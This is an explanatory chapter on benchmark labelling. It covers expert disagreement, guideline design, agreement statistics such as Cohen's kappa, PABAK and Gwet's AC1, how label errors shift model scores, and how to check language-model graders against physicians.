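The three experts disagreed most about a credit-scoring system and Article 9 of the Act, which deals with risk management. They gave it 1, 5 and 5. The benchmark uses the median, 5, as the reference label, so a model that answers 1 is four points off even though it agrees with one expert. One such label can affect the ranking. GPT-5's scores were on average 0.450 points away from the reference labels and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.458, a difference of about one point in total over 120 excerpts.

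Written explanations can show why experts disagree, which scores alone cannot. The annotators also rated how plausible each document was, and an excerpt about a traffic-monitoring system received 3, 2 and 5. One expert wanted more detail about how the company had handled its data. Another was suspicious because the document gave statistics for the system's bias but none for the remedies. The third found it consistent and convincing. None of them had made an obvious mistake, and they seem to have had different ideas of what makes a document credible.

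Some of the vagueness comes from the law itself. Courts had not yet interpreted the Act, and the technical standards that will spell out its requirements were unfinished. Inventing rules to fill these gaps would probably have made the experts agree more, but nobody could have checked whether the rules matched the law. Marino and colleagues instead describe their labels as a snapshot from September 2025. They also invited annotators to flag excerpts that were hard to score, but few did, which suggests that optional flags are a poor way to find contested items.

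### Guideline length and agreement

Ke and colleagues compared annotation tasks using seven datasets they built, each with 1,500 items. Five professional annotators, who were not specialists in the subjects, labelled every item independently. The table lists the tasks by guideline length.

| Task | Guideline length (characters) | Number of classes | Items on which 4 or 5 of 5 agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
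| Relevance of an image to a text | 3,907 | 3 | 89.9 |
| Privacy of disease questions | 4,499 | 2 | 80.1 |
| Medical terms in a text | 4,624 | 22 | 61.1 |
| Type of image | 7,668 | 24 | 82.5 |
| Type of payment | 9,236 | 31 | 86.1 |
| How identifiable an image is | 12,487 | 3 | 62.3 |
| Topic of a social media text | 27,529 | 15 | 44.8 |

Of the seven tasks, the one with the longest guideline has the lowest agreement, and the one with the shortest has the highest. The rank correlation between length and agreement is −0.57, but a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in five, so this does not show that long guidelines confuse people.

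The tasks also differ in text length and number of classes. The social media texts averaged 2,700 characters and the disease questions 22. Having fewer classes makes chance agreement more likely. Five people who label at random with two classes will produce four or five matching labels on 37.5 per cent of items, but with 31 equally common classes they will almost never do so. Disagreement may also affect guideline length, because a team that sees a lot of disagreement in its pilot will add rules. Measuring the effect of guideline length would require giving different annotators shorter or longer guidelines for the same items.

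Ke and colleagues also argue that the remaining disagreement reflects difficult items rather than unclear guidelines, because annotators almost never gave five different labels. This is weak evidence, because a rule with two plausible readings splits annotators between two labels, as it did over the tea house, and five different labels are impossible when there are only two or three classes.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment to test how instructions affect annotators' labels. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinion. The second received detailed guidelines and had to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as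 the second but received only a short definition.

Agreement by Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.20 when annotators gave personal opinions, 0.78 when they had the detailed guidelines and 0.15 when they had only the short definition. The short definition therefore did no better than asking for opinions. Annotators with the guidelines and those with the definition answered the same question, so the detail in the guidelines must account for most of the difference between them. This is good evidence that detailed guidelines can cause agreement, but it comes from one task with two labels. Legal or medical experts may respond less to guidelines because they bring firm views to the task.

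### One reading or many

Röttger and colleagues call guidelines that impose one reading prescriptive, and those that ask for each annotator's own view descriptive.

Prescriptive guidelines are easiest to justify when an organisation needs annotators to apply a particular policy. If a hospital has set a maximum dose, for example, pharmacists should label according to that limit whether or not they agree with it. Disagreement between annotators also becomes useful, because it means that someone has misapplied the guideline or that the guideline needs revising. Outsiders can challenge the chosen interpretation because it is written down. However, no guideline covers every case, and whoever writes it decides whose view counts.

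Descriptive guidelines suit questions on which competent people differ, such as whether a frail patient should have an operation. The labels then show which items are contested, and a tester can compare a model with the whole range of expert opinion instead of only the majority view. But a representative picture of opinion needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. Röttger and colleagues mention a study with 641 annotators that covered only 15 examples, and few medical benchmark projects could afford that many doctors. It is also hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a mistake when no answer counts as correct.

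Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they warn against failing to choose one. If half the pharmacists think they are applying hospital policy and the other half think they are giving their own opinion, the labels represent neither the policy nor the pharmacists' opinions.

A benchmark can also combine the two. Ke and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines but kept all five labels for each item, and they count a model's answer as correct if at least two annotators gave it, so either category is acceptable for the tea house. This scores models more fairly on contested items, but a model can score well while sorting one tea house under food and the next under leisure, which would make spending harder to track.

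### When the guideline is wrong

A strict guideline can raise agreement among annotators while making their labels less accurate. Suppose the pharmacists disagree about which doses are safe, so the builder adds a rule that any dose above the standard maximum is unsafe. The rule is easy to apply, so agreement rises sharply. But specialists in palliative care sometimes have good reasons to exceed the standard maximum for painkillers. Under the new rule, their answers count as wrong, which gives a model that always repeats the standard dose an advantage over one that answers as a specialist would.

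More annotators will not solve this problem. Suppose three annotators each give the wrong yes-or-no label 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

A majority vote among three annotators cuts the error rate from 10 to 2.8 per cent if their errors are independent. If all three learned the same misreading in a training session, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and voting will help less.

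An error in the guideline is the extreme case. Suppose the rule about maximum doses gives the wrong label on 5 per cent of items, and that annotators misapply the guideline on 10 per cent of all items, again independently. The share of wrong labels is then:

| Annotators | Wrong because annotators slipped (%) | Wrong because of the rule (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 14.0 |
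| 3 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Voting slightly increases the error that comes from the bad rule, because the majority outvotes an annotator who misapplies the rule and sometimes gives the right label by accident. The total error will not fall below 5 per cent, however many annotators the builder hires.

The agreement figures will not reveal the problem, just as they did not reveal the outdated doses in the ten-item drug benchmark. A better test is to give a sample of items to specialists who have not seen the guideline and ask for their own judgement. If palliative care doctors keep marking answers as safe that are unsafe under the guideline, the builder should change the rule.

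## Measuring agreement between annotators and its effect on scores

Benchmark papers usually support their labels with a single statistic for inter-annotator agreement. Researchers use several such statistics, and on the same labels one can be high while another is close to zero. None of them measures how much incorrect labels change the models' scores, which requires a separate calculation.

### The main statistics

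Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. If two pharmacists mark 100 answers right or wrong and give the same mark to 86 of them, their agreement p_o is 0.86. This measure is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. Two annotators who tossed coins instead of reading the answers would agree on about half of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, p_e, and dividing by the largest possible improvement on chance:

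κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The term p_e is the share of answers that one annotator marked right times the share that the other marked right, plus the same product for answers marked wrong. If each pharmacist marks half of the answers right, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

PABAK, short for "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa", sets chance agreement at one half for two labels, however often the annotators use each label:

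PABAK = 2p_o − 1

With k labels, PABAK is (k·p_o − 1) / (k − 1). It depends only on percent agreement (p_o) and the number of labels, so it adds no information beyond percent agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two labels, so on a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 can count for more than one between 4 and 5. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing ratings, which is why Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, describes it as the default for messy data from many annotators.

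Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of all marks that are "right". It is at most one half and falls as the split between the two labels becomes more uneven. A related coefficient, AC2, is for ordered scales.

### When most answers get the same label

Suppose the two pharmacists agree on 86 of 100 answers in each of two benchmarks. Each pharmacist marks 50 answers right in the first benchmark and 90 in the second.

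| | Each marks 50 right | Each marks 90 right |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "right" | 43 | 83 |
| Both mark "wrong" | 43 | 3 |
| Marks differ | 14 | 14 |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| PABAK | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most answers get the same label. Two annotators who each mark 90 per cent of answers as correct would agree on 82 per cent by chance, which leaves little room to do better than chance. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) use it in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* to argue for AC1.

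But the low kappa also reflects a real weakness in the labels. In the benchmark with 90 right answers, each pharmacist marked ten answers wrong, but only three of these were the same, compared with 43 of 50 in the balanced benchmark. If the benchmark is meant to catch dangerous advice, this disagreement is the most important fact about the labels, and PABAK obscures it. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of chest X-rays, makes a similar objection to PABAK. Most diseases are rare, so a statistic that removes the effect of rarity also removes useful information.

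PABAK and AC1 can be high even when annotators guess. If two people each mark a random 90 per cent of answers as right, they will agree on about 82 per cent. Their kappa is 0, but their PABAK is 0.64 and their AC1 is 0.78. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, warn of this and treat the coefficients as measuring different things. They recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting percent agreement and the frequency of each label alongside it.

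Kappa can also be misleading when raters agree on almost every item. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, yet kappa was 0.00. Kappa is always zero when one rater gives every item the same label and the other does not, whether they differ on one item or half of them, so a kappa of zero does not prove that anyone was guessing.

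In other cases kappa is the better guide. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed when making commercial recommendations. The stages matched in 95.1 per cent of cases, but over 96 per cent of each company's failures were at the first stage, so chance alone would produce 93.0 per cent agreement. Kappa was 0.29, which the study rightly considers the less misleading figure.

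In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two experts with doctorates in tax law rated the results for 28 issues on scales from 1 to 5, and nearly all their ratings were 4 or 5. On the form of the summaries, which covers readability and legal terminology, the experts gave the same rating 78.6 per cent of the time and never differed by more than one point. Their agreement on form was 0.98 when measured by AC2 but −0.11 when measured by kappa.

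The average ratings show how this happened. One expert must have given a 4 to four summaries and the other to two, with a 5 for all the rest, and they never gave a 4 to the same summary. Piccioli and colleagues conclude that kappa is not informative on its own here, and six ratings of 4 are too few to support a firm conclusion. But the AC2 of 0.98 shows only that both experts rated the summaries highly, not that they could tell a good summary from a slightly worse one, which raters must do if their ratings are to rank models.

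### The trouble with "substantial" agreement

Many papers describe their coefficient in words using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On this scale, values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and higher values "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary but recommended the scale as a useful guide.

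As the pharmacists' kappas show, one problem with the scale is that its labels depend on the proportion of "right" marks. Agreement on 86 answers is "substantial" if half of the marks are "right" but only "fair" if nine in ten are. The labels also depend on the choice of coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had "moderate" agreement by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" agreement by AC1 (0.757).

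*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against describing AC1 values with labels such as "substantial" and "almost perfect". PABAK has the same problem, but *RupeeBias* (2026) calls its PABAK values "almost perfect" for a task in which validators accepted the overwhelming majority of translations. On that scale, the two people who marked answers at random would have "substantial" agreement by either PABAK or AC1.

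A label such as "moderate" also leaves out the uncertainty of the estimate. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports moderate agreement, with an alpha of 0.512, between medical experts who judged whether statements written by models were factually correct. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.372 to 0.636, or from "fair" to "substantial".

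Whether labels are good enough depends on how far apart the compared models score, so no fixed threshold applies. Labels adequate for separating two models 30 points apart may be useless for separating two that are one point apart.

### How ten physicians graded 19,000 answers

MedQADE, a benchmark of German medical questions, has unusually detailed data on disagreement between experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) took 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for Germany's state examination. Five language models answered each question, producing 19,000 answers.

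Ten physicians marked each answer they graded as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Their guidelines included examples, such as a question asking which vitamin is important for blood clotting, where "phylloquinone", the chemical name of vitamin K, is correct but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too general. The physicians could also see the flashcard's own answer. They worked independently and did not hold a calibration session, in which annotators compare practice labels and discuss their differences.

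All ten physicians graded a core of 200 questions. Nine of them divided the other 3,600 so that two graded each question. If those two disagreed on any of the five answers, the tenth physician graded the whole question.

Philipp and colleagues calculated kappa on the core for all 45 pairs of physicians. The mean kappa over the five models was 0.612, with 84.1 per cent agreement and an alpha of 0.598. These figures exclude every pair of marks in which either physician abstained, so they may somewhat overstate agreement. The median physician abstained on 2.7 per cent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 per cent of answers to the hardest.

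The physicians agreed much less about how difficult the questions were. They rated each question easy, medium or hard, and alpha was only 0.208. The calculation weighted a disagreement between easy and hard four times as heavily as one between neighbouring ratings. The low agreement is unsurprising, because the guidelines asked for a personal impression and gave no criteria.

The two models from Google's Gemma family show the prevalence problem in real data. Physicians agreed on 89.1 per cent of the answers by the smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, and on 82.9 per cent of those by Gemma 3 27B. PABAK was therefore higher for the smaller model, at 0.783 against 0.659, but kappa was lower, at 0.618 against 0.656. Only 13.6 per cent of the smaller model's answers in the core were correct, so the physicians would often have agreed by chance. Someone who saw only the kappas might wrongly conclude that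 the physicians disagreed more about the smaller model's answers.

Outside the core, the first two physicians left 2,770 of 18,000 answers without a majority, and the tenth resolved 2,537 of them, or 91.6 per cent. With two possible labels, a third vote always breaks a tie unless the third person abstains, so this rate mostly measures how often the tenth physician was willing to give an opinion. The tenth physician also cast the deciding vote on about 14 per cent of the 18,000 answers, so if that physician was unusually strict, every model's score would be too low.

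The extra votes also created 120 new ties. This could happen when one of the first two physicians had abstained and the tenth disagreed with the one who had voted. In total, 374 of the 19,000 answers, or 2.0 per cent, ended up without a label.

### From wrong labels to wrong scores

A simple formula shows how wrong labels affect a score. Suppose annotators mark answers right or wrong and make a mistake on a share e of them, regardless of which model wrote the answer or whether it is right. A model with true accuracy a gets credit for right answers that the annotators mark correctly and for wrong answers that they mark incorrectly:

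observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the label error rate e is 0.1, a model with a true accuracy of 95 per cent appears to score 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, or 86 per cent. A model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent appears to score 82 per cent. The errors raise a weak model's score, so a true accuracy of 20 per cent appears as 26 per cent.

The better model stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 4 because errors of this kind multiply every gap between scores by 1 − 2e. The scores also become noisier. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, telling them apart with the same confidence would take about three times as many questions as with perfect labels.

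Percent agreement gives a rough estimate of each annotator's error rate, e. Two annotators who make independent mistakes at rate e will disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the answers. The MedQADE physicians disagreed on 15.9 per cent, so each would have been wrong on about 8.7 per cent. A majority of three such physicians would be wrong on only about 2 per cent, so a kappa of 0.612 is compatible with fairly accurate final labels. But this estimate assumes that every answer has a right label and the physicians' mistakes are independent. All of them saw the same flashcard answer, so an error on the card could have misled several at once.

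Label errors can distort scores much more when a benchmark measures how well a model finds something rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a disease, and the reference labels are right for 95 per cent of both the diseased and the healthy scans. Then 140 scans are labelled diseased, 45 of them wrongly. A model that correctly classifies 90 per cent of each group will flag about 90 of those 140, so it appears to find only 64 per cent of diseased scans. Its apparent accuracy on healthy scans barely changes. Simulations in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) showed the same pattern when one scan in ten was diseased.

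Random label errors shrink the gap between models, but errors that the labels share with one model can reverse the ranking, as the outdated doses did in the ten-item drug benchmark. For example, a benchmark might have 100 yes-or-no questions, ten of them with wrong labels. Model A answers 95 correctly and model B answers 90. If none of A's five mistakes match the wrong labels, A loses ten points on the mislabelled questions and five for its own mistakes, and scores 85. If three of B's ten mistakes match wrong labels, B loses seven points on the mislabelled questions and seven for its other mistakes, and scores 86. If all ten of its mistakes matched, B would score 100.

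Existing studies mostly find that rankings are more stable than scores. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) simulated grading errors by flipping labels at random 1,000 times, and the average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.933 and 0.975. *XL-SafetyBench* notes that this does not rule out systematic bias, which is the kind of error that could reverse a ranking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels on a set of difficult images. Accepting the corrected labels alongside the originals raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points. The old and new rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.90, so about one pair of models in twenty changed order. A high correlation across all models therefore gives little assurance about the order of two models with similar scores.

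The choice of expert can also change a score when neither expert has made an obvious mistake. Piccioli and colleagues had their two tax lawyers list the legal issues in the same 20 judgments, after the lawyers had written guidelines together and practised on 20 other judgments. One lawyer listed 47 issues, and the other listed 37 of those 47. The language model found 28 issues that were on both lists, so it scored 60 per cent against the longer list and 76 per cent against the shorter one.

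Kim and colleagues tried to keep such differences from affecting comparisons by having each expert judge all the systems' answers to a given question. They argue that comparisons between systems therefore remain reliable despite the moderate alpha. This design corrects for differences in strictness, because a harsh expert is harsh on every system, but not for an expert being more easily convinced by one system's style of writing. The largest difference in factuality they found between systems with and without access to retrieved documents was about 6 per cent, which a modest bias of this kind could produce.

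### Checking whether the labels are right

High agreement does not rule out a bias shared by the annotators or show that other experts would give the same labels. The confidence intervals for MedQADE reflect uncertainty about the choice of questions but treat the ten physicians as fixed. All ten were co-authors of the study, and their affiliations suggest that eight worked in neurology departments, although the questions came from general examination material. A panel of surgeons and family doctors might have graded some answers differently.

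The word "expert" can also cover very different levels of experience. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) validated labels for models' medical reasoning with two fourth-year clinical students, whom the paper calls domain experts. They agreed 94 per cent of the time on the label that matters most to the paper's argument, and their kappa on the full three-way task was 0.61. Neither figure shows whether experienced doctors would agree with the students.

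Finding out whether labels are right requires comparing them with something other than more annotators from the same group. In an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues flagged a question if at least half of the models with a readable answer agreed on an answer that differed from the reference label. They flagged 1,140 of 48,662 questions. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these against authoritative sources, such as official databases of software flaws.

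The reference label was wrong in 238 cases (23.8 per cent) and right in 653. In 16 cases both the label and the models' answer were wrong, and 91 remained uncertain. One wrong label gave the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data as 60 bytes instead of 52.

Berriche and colleagues checked only questions on which many models disagreed with the label, so the 23.8 per cent is not the benchmarks' overall error rate. The 238 errors amount to about 0.5 per cent of all the questions, but nobody checked the questions on which fewer models disagreed. Their method also cannot find a wrong label if most models make the same mistake as the annotators.

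GPT-5.4 was also one of the models under test, so it was judging disagreements that involved its own answers. Two people independently reviewed 50 of its decisions, agreeing on 94 per cent of them (kappa 0.68), and confirmed 46 after settling their differences. Disagreement among models is a good way to choose which labels to check, but almost two-thirds of the flags were false alarms, so disagreement alone is a poor reason to change a label.

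### Keeping every label or choosing one

When experts still disagree after someone has checked the facts, the benchmark builder can reduce their labels to one or keep the whole distribution. Suppose ten physicians assess whether a frail patient should have an operation, and six say yes. With a majority label, a model gets full credit for answering yes and none for answering no, as if all ten had agreed. If the score is instead the share of physicians who gave the same answer, yes scores 0.6 and no scores 0.4.

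Scoring each answer by the share of experts who gave it, instead of by the majority label, can considerably change the gap between two models. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 yes-or-no questions, the experts are unanimous on 80 and split six to four on 20. Models A and B both match the experts on all 80 unanimous questions. On the other 20, A gives the majority answer 12 times and B 8 times. With majority labels, A scores 92 and B scores 88. With shares, A scores 90.4 and B scores 89.6. A's lead, which comes entirely from the questions that split the experts, falls from 4 points to 0.8.

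Researchers who have the distribution of annotators' answers can drop contested questions or check whether a model does badly only where experts disagree. Menzner and Leidner argue that when several answers are defensible, researchers should often preserve the disagreement instead of using a reliability threshold to hide it.

A single label per question is easiest to justify when the question has a factual answer. If a packet is 52 bytes long and three in ten experts say 60, a model should not receive 0.3 points for repeating their mistake. A single label is also easier to explain, and most benchmarks have too few annotators to estimate how opinion is distributed. Even with ten physicians, a seven-to-three split is compatible with about 40 to 89 per cent of all physicians holding the majority view. Two annotators per question, as in most of MedQADE, provide almost no information about the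 distribution.

A benchmark builder can also remove questions that have no clear answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found many such questions among those with suspicious labels, including some with duplicate options or nearly equivalent answers. It argues that these questions may still be useful for training, where errors average out, but are poor benchmark items because the ranking treats every label as correct. Removing questions with duplicate options is sensible, but removing every question on which doctors disagree would leave a medical benchmark without some of the hardest decisions in medicine.

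For most benchmarks, a reasonable compromise is to use a single label for facts and settled policies, and the share of experts who chose each label for matters of judgement, if there are enough experts. If the builder publishes the annotators' original labels, anyone can calculate the scores both ways and see whether the ranking changes.

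## Replacing expert graders with a language model

The reference label for a multiple-choice question can be reused for every new model, because a program can compare any model's answer with it, but an expert's mark on a written answer applies only to that answer. For MedQADE, the benchmark of German medical questions, ten physicians marked 19,000 answers from five models. Each additional model would produce 3,800 more answers and, with two physicians per answer, require 7,600 more marks. Many researchers therefore use a grader model (also called an LLM judge), which is a language model that marks another model's answers.

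Benchmark builders could avoid the problem by using only multiple-choice questions, but the options can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) rewrote exam questions so that models could rely less on the options. They removed the options from some questions and, in others, replaced the right answer with a statement that none was correct. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 31 points lower on the rewritten Polish exams and 28.4 points lower on the English versions.

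Grader models have advantages over experts. The five models in MedQADE answered all 26,598 questions in the pool, but physicians graded the answers to only one question in seven. Philipp and colleagues also had nine grader models mark all 19,000 of those answers, producing 171,000 marks. If the builder changes the guideline, a grader model can mark every answer again, while experts would have to start over. Using one grader model for every answer also prevents a model from losing points because its answers happened to go to a strict physician.

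### Checking a grader against people

Researchers usually defend a grader model by showing that its marks agree with human marks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) objects that this proves little if the human marks are unreliable. Its example is SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that human annotators compared five at a time, rating fluency and other qualities from 1 to 5. Researchers who later tested grader models on SummEval used other scales and had the grader rate summaries one at a time or in pairs, and one paper did not define fluency for the grader. Given these differences, even a high correlation would not make clear what the grader and the annotators had agreed about.

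Annotators' subjectivity can also affect the scores through the grader. Suppose a hospital tests two graders against three pharmacists who fail any answer without a warning about side effects. The stricter grader will agree with them more often, so the hospital will choose it and from then on score every model by those three pharmacists' standard.

A careful check has four parts:

1. Experts mark a random sample of answers from every model under test, without seeing the grader's marks or knowing which model wrote each answer.
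2. The tester holds out each expert in turn and compares that expert's marks with the majority of the others. The average shows how well a typical expert matches the panel, and the grader has to come close to it.
3. For each tested model separately, the tester counts the wrong answers that the grader passed and the right answers that it failed.
4. The tester checks whether the grader is more generous to its own answers, or those of related models, than to everyone else's.

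### How close graders came to physicians

Philipp and colleagues gave the grader models almost the same instructions as the physicians, including the flashcard's answer for guidance. They compared each model's grades with the majority verdict of the ten physicians on the 200 questions that all ten had marked.

| | Cohen's kappa with the physicians' majority | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out physician (average) | 0.709 | 88.3 |
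| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the best grader, agreed with the majority of ten physicians at a kappa of 0.694. The average physician scored slightly higher, at 0.709, when held out and compared with the majority of the other nine. Holding physicians out changes the conclusion, because two individual physicians agreed with each other at an average kappa of only 0.612, which would make the model look better than human. A majority is easier to agree with than a single colleague because individual errors mostly cancel out.

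The 95 per cent confidence interval for Gemini 3 Flash runs from 0.619 to 0.754, so the model could be as good as a typical physician or clearly worse. Combining graders helped little. The best group of five, voting by majority, beat Gemini 3 Flash alone by 0.001, even though Philipp and colleagues picked the group using the same 200 questions.

The comparison excludes answers on which the physician or the model grader abstained. Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two graders closest to the physicians, never abstained. Five of the other seven graders abstained on at most 0.51 per cent of answers. The two smallest abstained more, but Qwen3-4B did so slightly less often on hard questions than on easy ones.

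This slightly favours the physicians in the table, since they could skip answers they felt unable to judge. It is also a practical problem, because a hospital might plan to let the grader handle routine answers and send doubtful ones to a doctor, but a grader that never abstains will not send any. More abstentions would help only if they fell on answers the grader would otherwise misgrade, which Philipp and colleagues did not test.

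### Favouring its own answers

Five of the nine graders had also generated answers under test. Philipp and colleagues compared the marks each of these five gave its own answers with the average mark that graders from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five gave their own answers higher marks, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B marked its own 4.4 points lower. Graders also gave higher marks to another model from their own family in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

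These differences are large enough to matter. According to the physicians' grades, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 66.0 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-5 Nano 56.6 per cent, a gap of 9.4 points.

But the measure does not separate self-preference from general leniency. Suppose a grader passes 60 per cent of its own answers and unrelated graders pass 50 per cent of them. If its pass rate for everyone else's answers is also 10 points higher than theirs, the grader is lenient, and the ranking may be unaffected. If it marks everyone else's answers as the other graders do, the whole 10 points is self-preference. To separate the two, the tester has to measure the gap on unrelated models' answers too and subtract it. The other graders may also be wrong, so the physicians' marks, which exist for nearly all the answers, would be a better standard than the graders' average.

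The easiest precaution is to use a grader from a model family that is not being tested, as Philipp and colleagues recommend where feasible. They also suggest panels of graders from several families, and advise benchmark builders to name their grader. An unrelated grader can still favour one model's style over another's.

### When errors differ between models

High average agreement between a language model grader and experts does not guarantee a fair comparison between two models. Suppose model A writes short answers, and the grader sometimes fails correct ones for lack of detail. Model B writes long, confident answers, and the grader sometimes misses a mistake in the middle. These errors lower A's score and raise B's, even if the grader agrees with experts on most answers.

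| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, according to the experts | 70 | 66 |
| Right answers that the grader failed | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong answers that the grader passed | 2 | 8 |
| Score from the grader | 64 | 72 |
| Agreement with the experts (%) | 90 | 90 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 90 per cent of each model's answers. Over all 200 answers, its kappa is 0.77, higher than the average for held-out physicians in MedQADE, and it passes the same number of answers as the experts. Yet its grades put model A 8 points behind, while the experts' grades put it 4 points ahead. Adding more questions would not correct the ranking, but would make it look more certain.

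The error in each score is the number of wrong answers passed minus the number of right answers failed, divided by the total number of answers. A tester can estimate this error from an expert-marked sample and subtract it, but the sample has to be fairly large. With error rates like these, 200 expert-marked answers per model would be enough to estimate the shift between the two models to within about 6 points either way, and so to detect the 12-point shift here. Estimating it to within 2 points would take about 1,850 answers per model, which would remove much of the saving from using a language model as the grader.

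In the Polish exam study, Lasik and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to mark open-ended answers and compared its marks with those of medical experts on 743 answers from four models. Kappa was 0.649. The grader passed 270 answers and the experts passed 220. These figures imply that the grader passed about 83 answers that the experts failed, and failed about 33 that the experts passed.

The grader misjudged similar shares of both groups, passing 16 per cent of the answers the experts had failed and failing 15 per cent of those they had passed. It passed too many overall because most of the answers it graded were wrong, not because it was lenient. A grader like this inflates the scores of weak models most.

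A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found six recurring patterns. In some, the answer contained the expected phrase but also an unnecessary addition with a mistake. In others, the model had used nonexistent medical terms, including mixtures of Polish and English. The grader relied more on overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the text. Two of the four models, Bielik and PLLuM, were developed for Polish, while the other two were general models. If the general models wrote worse Polish, the grader probably gave them more undeserved credit. Counting the grader's errors separately for each model would show whether it did.

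The expert grading in this check is less solid than it looks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.921, but this was measured on only 15 control items each, after one of the six experts was removed as an outlier. In addition, 167 answers were discarded because the question was unclear or outdated. This was sensible, but it means the 0.649 describes the grader's performance on the clearer questions.

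### When experts barely agree

Grader models face a harder test when the label is an expert's opinion than when the question has a right answer, as medical exam questions usually do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. A language model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

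At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair only 53 per cent of the time, which is about chance. After discussion, agreement was 49 per cent. It reached 68 per cent only for revised preferences about which the researchers reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, for which they estimate human agreement at 77 per cent.

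The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60 per cent of the pairs, and the weakest on about 41 per cent. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so most of the models' scores are indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents, so a model that does well at other work is not necessarily a good grader.

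Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A tester who finds a bias like this can often reduce it by changing the prompt.

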